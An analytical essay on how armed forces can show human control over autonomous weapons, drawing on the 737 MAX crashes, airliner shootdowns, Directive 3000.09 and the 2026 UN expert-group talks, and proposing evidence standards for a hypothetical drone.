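The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a recent case of a recurring failure in civil aviation, and their public record is much fuller than that of any weapon. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, false data from a single sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the wings appear to meet the air at too steep an angle.

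The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement caused by such a malfunction and correct it immediately. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", with less demanding safety requirements. In the terms used for weapons, Boeing gave the pilots safeguard credit.

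Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser on the tail as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in flight would also set off other alarms, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem to diagnose. In both crashes, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared because the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes.

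Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. It had assumed that a pilot could respond in about four seconds, according to CBS News, and it later acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong. Fortune (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in 2012 and concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had handled the same malfunction. The captain turned off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about warnings concerning speed, altitude and the feel of the controls. The NTSB's account of this conversation does not mention the repeated nose-down movements. On the next flight, MCAS pushed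 the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed. When a crew compensates for a system's failure, the failure can stay hidden because the flight lands safely and nobody investigates it.

Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin directing pilots to an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the bulletin described how the nose-down movements would repeat but did not mention MCAS. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it. The committee thinks Boeing and the FAA overemphasised the pilots' actions and played down the design.

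That January, the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the draft review found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

The FAA had also estimated the risk of further crashes using its formal risk-assessment method, and had let the MAX keep flying. The committee titled this part of its report "Gambling with the Public's Safety". Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about pilots. If a regulator expects 99 crews in 100 to cope and only 90 do, crashes will be ten times as frequent as it predicted.

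Reminding pilots of the procedure was evidently not enough in Ethiopia. The flight data suggest that the crew turned off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the bulletin directed, but the nose was already too low, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor appears to have been on again. The pilots briefly used it to raise the nose, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

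The case does not match the sequence perfectly. Boeing developed a software update after the first crash, but the second happened before airlines had it. The previous Lion Air crew had survived the malfunction, so it was not absurd to hope that others would. And the public evidence does not clear the pilots of every mistake. Democratic staff wrote the House report without their Republican colleagues, and the NTSB's chairman stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, as AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes. But the NTSB's findings support the committee's main point that crews did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

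### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Investigators of the MAX crashes had advantages that investigators of a mistaken attack usually lack. They had flight recorders, and an international agreement let the American agency take part in the inquiries led by Indonesia and Ethiopia. An armed force usually investigates itself and decides what to publish. An air crash is also hard to overlook, while an army that hits a farm lorry may record it as a destroyed military vehicle.

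The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft all had the same software, and the crashes were so alike that investigators could soon connect them. Mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons vary more, partly because enemies change how they behave. Investigators may therefore find it harder to tell whether two attacks had the same cause.

Grounding an airliner costs money, but withdrawing an air-defence weapon during a war may lead to deaths. An army could therefore be right to keep using a weapon with a known fault, even where an airline would be wrong to keep flying a faulty aircraft. This is a reason to accept the risk openly and place extra limits on the weapon, but it doesn't make a false account of what caused a failure any more useful.

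The pilots' task also differed from a weapon operator's, because they had to overcome a malfunction rather than decide whether to use force. They had switches that could stop the malfunction, and the main question was how many crews would use them correctly in time. In the lorry case, even a perfect response after the operator saw the picture would have been too late.

### Bode and Watts's 28 air defence systems

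A weak human check can also spread without an accident, if armed forces come to regard it as normal. Bode and Watts argue that this has happened with air defence. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems that at least 60 states have used, including short-range guns and missiles, longer-range weapons such as Patriot, and defences against ballistic missiles. They also described each system's upgrades to see whether machines had taken over more of the work.

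Bode and Watts could not observe the crews, so they used two indirect measures of human control. One was the time a system in automatic mode takes between detecting a target and attacking it. This was reportedly about six seconds for several short-range systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. The other was how many targets a system can track and attack at once. Russia's S-400 can reportedly attack 36, with a response time of nine or ten seconds. They doubt that anybody can deliberate properly at such speeds.

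The measures are relevant, but they describe the machine, not what a crew does with it. A crew may operate a fast system in manual mode, or have longer to decide than the machine needs to fire. A faster machine can even give people more time. If a missile will arrive in 30 seconds and the computer finishes its work in six seconds instead of 20, the operator has up to 24 seconds to decide instead of ten, provided the system waits for her decision.

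The catalogue's sources also limit what it can show. Bode and Watts relied on public material, much of it from manufacturers, who may exaggerate a system's abilities and are unlikely to publicise failed tests. Sources also differ in what they mean by "autonomous". The rules of engagement, which affect whether crews use automatic mode at all, are often secret and change during a conflict. Bode and Watts therefore call their entries indicative, not definite. They also chose some systems because those had shot down airliners, so the catalogue is not a random sample.

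Bode and Watts conclude from the catalogue and several case studies that decades of practice have made the operator's reduced role an unspoken norm. Because it became routine, states began to treat it as acceptable without openly debating it. Bode and Watts fear this will undercut efforts in Geneva to agree on a higher standard for new weapons.

Some evidence suggests that people treat existing systems as a benchmark. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". It reasoned that these weapons have tight limits, attack munitions instead of people and allow a human to override them. If even campaigners accept an override without asking how often operators could use it, governments will probably do the same.

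But an unspoken norm is difficult to prove. States might accept a minimal human role in air defence only because missiles arrive so quickly, and still require more human control over weapons that target vehicles. To show that the standard is falling elsewhere, researchers would need cases in which officials cited air defence to justify approving another kind of weapon. Some upgrades also help operators judge targets. The French manufacturer Thales says the infrared camera on its Crotale system lets people see what the radar has detected and can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. The catalogue is reasonable evidence that automation in air defence has grown, but the claim that this has lowered the standard of control for other weapons is not established.

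### Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

Bode and Watts also study airliners that air-defence crews shot down. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

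The captain heard that the aircraft was descending towards him, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. This may be partly because Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy jet landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found the Navy jet. The Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data, but its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

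On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran with a Russian-made Tor-M1, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. An Iranian commander said the crew had received warnings of cruise missiles, mistook the airliner for one and could not reach their superiors for permission to fire. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Bode and Watts think the crew were probably operating the weapon manually, because its computer would not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. Their account relies on official statements and press reports from the first days afterwards, so it should be treated with caution.

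Both crews expected an attack, had little time and lacked information that could have identified the airliner. Those conditions are likely to recur wherever armed forces on high alert operate near civilian air routes. The switched track number, a fault in how Aegis presented information, did not recur. The Iranian crew instead seem to have had too little information about the traffic around them and no working link to their commanders.

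There is also no evidence that wrongly blaming the crew of the Vincennes for the first shootdown led to the second. The weapons came from different countries, and nobody has shown that Iran approved the Tor-M1 based on American findings. Iranian officials did blame human error within days of the second shootdown, which could have led them to overlook the weapon's isolation from the wider radar network. To tell whether it did, we would need to know what Iran changed afterwards.

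### How to tell whether a remedy removed the cause

After a failure, armed forces sometimes change the system or its oversight rather than only blaming the operator. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy began a seven-year research project that led to changes in how Aegis presents information to its crews, intended to remove obvious sources of error. The US Army, which had missed earlier warnings about Patriot, added oversight to engagement decisions after the losses of 2003, but it made crew training only slightly longer and did not substantially change the kind of training crews received. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but object that states kept adding automation without reconsidering how much a crew can supervise.

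A new design does not prove that the fault is gone. Boeing said that its work on the revised MAX had involved more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). These totals alone do not show that pilots can now handle a faulty sensor. Boeing would need results from tests in which the sensor failed, because flights with a working sensor would reveal little about the fault that caused the crashes.

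The army with the invented drones should first describe the sequence of events that caused the wrong attack. Two drones found targets at the same moment, one operator had to judge both pictures, and the second drone attacked because she did not respond in time. Testers should then recreate those events with the original drones. If no trial reproduces the attack on the civilian vehicle, the testers have probably left out part of the cause, as Boeing did when it left the accompanying alarms out of its simulator tests.

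Next, the army should repeat the test with the redesigned drones and ordinary crews. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 representative trials without a failure to support a claim that the risk under these conditions is no higher than 1 per cent. It should test retraining in the same way. If trained operators handle simultaneous alerts as reliably as the redesigned drones do, the army does not need to replace the drones. If they do not, the accident report should not list retraining as a solution.

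The US National Transportation Safety Board asked for something similar after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its recommendations included "robust tools and methods" for checking manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots respond to dangerous failures (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). It also wanted manufacturers to change alerts, procedures or training where pilots might not behave as assumed. An army could adopt the same rule without publishing anything about its weapons.

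Testers should also look for faults that the change introduces. A drone that turns away without confirmation will sometimes miss a lawful target, and an enemy could exploit this by jamming the link. The change may still be worthwhile, but only if the army knows what it is giving up. Patriot's standby procedure was supposed to give crews a second look, but it also created a new way to fire a missile by mistake.

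Even 300 successful trials cannot cover everything that happens in a war, so the army should keep checking after it deploys the new drone. It should record near misses as well as wrong attacks, including every time an operator barely stops a wrong attack. If the army counts these near misses only as proof that human control works, it will lose the kind of warning that the Lion Air crew's safe landing could have given.

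## What do the rules require, and what should follow when control is not established?

No treaty would oblige the army in the hypothetical drone example to run those 300 trials or to show anyone the results. The law of war, national policies and supply contracts all contain duties that bear on human control, but most require an army to have some kind of control or to satisfy its own officials that it does. None of the rules below requires a government to prove to outsiders that a person controlled a particular attack, although a court hearing a case may ask for evidence.

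### Who reviews a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a state cannot do this for an AI weapon without examining how its developers designed it. Software trained on unrepresentative data may keep misidentifying the same kind of target, and a badly designed display may show an operator more than she can take in.

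Reviewers decide whether an army can use the weapon lawfully. A careful reviewer might have approved the invented drone on the condition that each operator had only one. But each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not require it to publish the result. The article also does not bind states that have not joined the protocol, such as Türkiye and the United States. The Pentagon still requires legal reviews under its own policy, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

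The American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires more than a legal review. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Two hundred abort tests without any jamming would probably not meet that requirement. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the area and time the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator.

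The directive requires new tests if the system's operating state changes, for instance because the software keeps learning. That rule might not have helped the people on the lorry, because the drone itself did not change when the commander gave each operator two. The directive also requires periodic reviews of training and procedures, and one of those might have caught the problem. An army would be safer if a change in staffing or setting triggered a new review, as a change in software does.

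The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires that Congress be notified of each waiver. Congress also receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These reports cover weapons and deployments, so they may not show who controlled a given strike. The directive applies only to weapons, so it presumably excludes targeting software such as Maven. These duties come from the directive's 2023 version and later acts of Congress, so the update the White House ordered in June 2026 may have changed some of them.

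### What the UN expert group adopted in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, the expert group in Geneva agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a few days later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise both. They also include measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk at different stages of a weapon's life.

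The wording on control is a compromise. In March, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Mako and Al-Thani. In September, the chairman and the Turkish delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" may describe only the judgment. Governments that disagree about whether a person must control the weapon could probably all accept that wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts "human" first, reporting that the text affirms the need for "human control and judgment".

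The chairman also made it harder to argue that a weapon falls outside the discussion. The elements exclude some weapons whose users have picked a specific group of targets. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, he explained that this means a group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. A category within which the weapon chooses its own targets does not count. So an army that orders a drone to look for military trucks cannot claim that it chose the target and that the drone is therefore not autonomous.

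The provisions on testing lost much of their detail. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chairman explained on 3 September that the draft's new wording requires only that people be able to understand something, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. A weapon could meet that requirement even if the operator on duty had never understood it. A speaker at a United Nations meeting had earlier praised the draft for covering automation bias, reviews of modified weapons, reliability, predictability and traceability. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer mentions the last three, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. Of the three, traceability would have mattered most for proof, because investigators need records to reconstruct who knew what and when.

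The draft that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) discussed in March stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That rules out blaming the machine after a wrong attack, but an army could accept that principle and still keep no records.

Governments also disagree about how much the elements add to existing law. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects states' existing duties, and that each state will review weapons according to its own obligations. It does not think the references to control create a new legal standard or require constant direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. A post listed by the Lieber Institute concludes that the final report does little more than repeat the law of war.

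| Rule | What it requires | Who has to be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon review under Additional Protocol I | The state determines whether the law prohibits the weapon's use | The state's own reviewers |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The design allows appropriate human judgment, and the weapon passes realistic tests | Senior Pentagon officials, with reports to Congress |
| Duty to verify targets | Attackers do everything feasible to check the target | The attacking force, and a court if a case reaches one |
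| UN elements of September 2026 | Control and human judgment ensure compliance with the law | Nobody yet, because the elements are not a treaty |

Drafters of a future treaty could add a duty to prove control without settling what "control" means. They could require armed forces to record when the operator saw each target and whether the abort link was working, and to give those records to an independent examiner.

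### The votes of October and November

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so even a majority this large could not adopt a treaty there.

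Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) explained that campaign groups wanted it to approve one year of negotiations on a new protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have until 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. For the next two years, governments that claim human control will probably have to meet only the existing rules.

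### What a promise in a contract can establish

A supplier can ask for stricter limits than the law requires. In a briefing listed by UNODA (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces carry out legal reviews and assurance and specify how people and machines will interact. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over such limits. According to Mako and Al-Thani, the Pentagon resisted additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its resulting agreement with OpenAI, another AI company, referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

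None of these terms would show that a person controlled an attack. "Any lawful use" adds no requirement beyond the law, and if Sari is right, an attack can be lawful without anyone having controlled it. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would prevent some uses if the armed force followed it. But it would not cover an officer who approved a list of targets without reading it, because software that leaves the decision to her is not fully autonomous.

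The effect of citing existing policy in a supplier's contract depends on what the policy requires. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons as long as their design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A new version would also change what the contract requires, unless the contract fixes the version in force on the day of signing.

A contract could produce evidence if it gave the supplier a right to inspect logs or required the customer to report every time someone bypassed the human check. Even then, a company whose model runs on a secret network may not learn which attacks the model contributed to. It would also need a recording of the operator's screen and her orders, which the armed force holds. A promise of human control therefore shows only what the parties agreed to do. If the force breaks the promise, the supplier may be entitled to end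 the contract, but it can do so only if it learns of the breach.

There are reasons for governments, rather than suppliers, to set the limits. Voters can remove a government that uses force badly but have no such power over a software company, and an army cannot easily plan around a supplier that may withdraw during a war. But a supplier may know better than its customer where its model fails, and it can reasonably refuse to sell the model for a use that nobody has tested. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, writing on allAfrica, suggests that African governments require suppliers to disclose targeting functions and test results, with a new assessment after software changes. That would help the buyer understand the weapon, which is one of the conditions for control.

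### What the army can say about its drones

Armed forces would call the invented drone a loitering munition. Suppose the army reviews its first 60 attacks. For 36 of them, screen recordings show that the operator opened a clear picture within a second and had no other alert to handle. She had nine seconds left to judge it, and operators in the trials had needed at most eight. The radio link was working, her orders let her refuse any target, and tests had shown that crews with her training could recognise the drone's usual errors. In four attacks, two alerts arrived together and the operator opened the second picture too late. For the other 20, the army has only a log showing that an operator was on duty and a picture was sent, with no abort recorded.

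The claim of control is supported for 36 attacks, contradicted for four and not established for 20. The army should withdraw any statement that a person controlled every attack. It could publish this instead:

> In 36 of our 60 attacks, an operator saw a clear picture of the target and had the time and the means to stop the attack. In four, the operator saw the picture too late. For the other 20, we have no record of when the operator saw the picture, so we do not know whether anyone could have stopped the attack. We have not tested the abort signal against jamming. Each operator now has only one drone.

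Unless the army knows why the recordings of 20 attacks are missing, it should not estimate the failures in those attacks from the 40 it recorded. Four failures in 40 would suggest about two in the other 20, but the recorder may be most likely to fail when the console is busy, which is also when two alerts arrive together.

### Giving the operator no credit

Until the army has measured how many wrong targets its operators catch, it should plan as if they catch none. Suppose it accepts at most 10 wrong attacks in 1,000, and farm lorries again make up 5 per cent of the drone's targets by day and 0.1 per cent by night. If operators caught 90 per cent of the errors, there would be five wrong attacks in 1,000 by day, which is within the limit. If they caught none, there would be 50 by day and one by night, so the army should use the drone only at night.

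The operators should stay at their consoles because they may still prevent some wrong attacks. The 36 well-documented attacks show that an operator could have stopped the drone, but not how reliably operators recognise a lorry, so they are not yet a reason to credit operators with preventing wrong attacks. The army can measure this reliability by placing lorries among the targets in a trial.

Assuming that operators catch nothing is deliberately pessimistic, and it can increase civilian deaths if the army grounds the drone by day and shells the same road with artillery instead. The army should judge the alternatives by the same standard before choosing one.

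### Limiting targets, area and time

The army can also reduce the risk by shortening the drone's search. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters is about 63 per cent during a two-hour search and 15 per cent during a 20-minute search. The drone is also less likely to find an army truck in 20 minutes, but a commander who has just received a report of one loses little by searching briefly.

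The Red Cross wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", and to ban those that target people directly (ICRC (2026) summarises its proposals). Tanks and military radars are military by nature, while a farm lorry becomes a military objective only in some circumstances, such as when soldiers use it to carry ammunition. The restriction would help by ruling out objects that are targets only because of how someone is using them. It would not solve the problem with this drone, because an army truck is also military by nature and the drone can mistake a farm lorry for one. Limiting the drone to tanks would probably help more, if it recognises them reliably.

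The army should present such limits as a way to reduce the risk, without claiming that they establish control.

### Collecting evidence or suspending use

Some of the missing evidence is easy to collect. The 20 unrecorded attacks may never be explained, but the army can save every screen recording from now on. A trial with two alerts at once needs only the existing drones and a few crews. The army should start with the evidence that could change a decision soonest. If it wants to give operators two drones again, it should start with the two-alert trial. If the enemy has begun to jam radio signals, testing the abort function under jamming is more urgent.

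Suspension makes sense when a weapon was approved on a claim of control that the evidence now contradicts, or when no limit on its use would reduce the expected harm enough. In this case the army should stop giving operators two drones at once, because four recorded attacks show that the arrangement fails. It doesn't need to ground the drone if the night-time figures prove reliable.

A besieged unit may have no other way to stop an attack. Its commander could then decide to keep using two drones per operator, knowing the risk. The American waiver offers a model for such an exception, since a named official has to grant it and Congress has to be told. The army should record who made the exception, why, and when it ends. While the exception lasts, the army should not claim that the operators control every attack.

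### Is control spread over the weapon's whole life?

Just Security presents control as a series of judgments by different people. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, where, against what and for how long. Operators guide it, watch it and can stop it, but in some ways they have the least control of anyone. If that is right, an assessor should concentrate on the decisions of developers and commanders rather than on an operator's ten seconds at a console.

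Using the hypothetical drone only at night cuts wrong attacks from 50 in 1,000 to one in 1,000. If it were also used by day, an operator who caught 90 per cent of the errors would still miss five. A single order from a commander restricting when the drone is used can therefore protect more civilians than a good operator checking hundreds of attacks.

But those earlier judgments gave nobody control over the attack on the lorry. An army that relies on the life-cycle view can fairly claim people set the limits within which the drone attacked. If it says a person controlled the attack, most listeners will think someone could have saved the people on the lorry.

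The life-cycle view also means an army needs more evidence. It has to show that the developers' data suited the area, that the commander understood the test results and that the weapon received the limits she set. Just Security itself warns against "vague assurances of human control" and calls on states to specify who exercises judgment, when and where, which most official statements do not do.

### Could anyone prove control during a missile attack?

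To illustrate the American objection to a single standard, Mako and Al-Thani write that a defensive system shooting down drones under heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city. They also report the American worry that fixed standards would handicap a force against enemies who accept no such limits. An operator who had to judge 30 missiles in 30 seconds would have one second for each, and many would get through.

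This is a good argument against requiring a person to control each interception, but a much weaker one against requiring evidence, because a computer can record what happened without slowing anyone down. The record would show that nobody controlled the individual launches, and the force could admit that.

It could still support a narrower claim. An officer might have switched the system to automatic at 2.14 a.m. because radar showed a large missile attack in airspace closed to civil flights, and switched it back at 2.20. The mode-change log, the order closing the airspace and tests of how often the system misidentifies aircraft would be good evidence for that decision. The exception should end with the attack. Friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq in 2003, so a Patriot crew that left automatic mode on between attacks would have exposed those flights to the computer's errors.

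An army could check a random sample of ordinary strikes instead of investigating thousands one by one. If an examiner picked 100 at random and found that a person had controlled all of them, the rule of three would put the share of uncontrolled attacks at no more than about 3 per cent. The army could then make a well-supported claim about the campaign, though not about any particular strike outside the sample.

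### Would the evidence help an enemy?

Disclosure would sometimes help an enemy. The army's proposed statement reveals that nobody has tested the abort signal against jamming, which gives an enemy a reason to jam it. An enemy who knew that the drone flew only at night could move his trucks by day. Governments also want to protect their industries, and Türkiye said in Geneva that it does not accept any duty to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

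However, an assessor can usually learn more about whether an operator could have stopped an attack from screen recordings, timings and orders than from source code. An independent examiner with a security clearance could study these records in secret. Congress's defence committees already receive reports on autonomous weapons and routinely handle secret material. They could ask for such records from a sample of attacks with the annual report.

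The public statement can also leave out information that would help the enemy, as long as the army narrows the claim to match. The army could say that operators were able to stop the 36 attacks "with the radio link working", without disclosing that it has not tested the abort signal against jamming. It could also keep the night-time limit secret, because the claim doesn't depend on it.

Secrecy remains an obstacle in countries without an independent examiner or a legislature that can demand the files. Outsiders there may never be able to tell whether a claim of human control is well founded, and a government with good evidence will get no credit for it. A government that cannot show its evidence to anyone independent can decline to discuss who controlled the attack.
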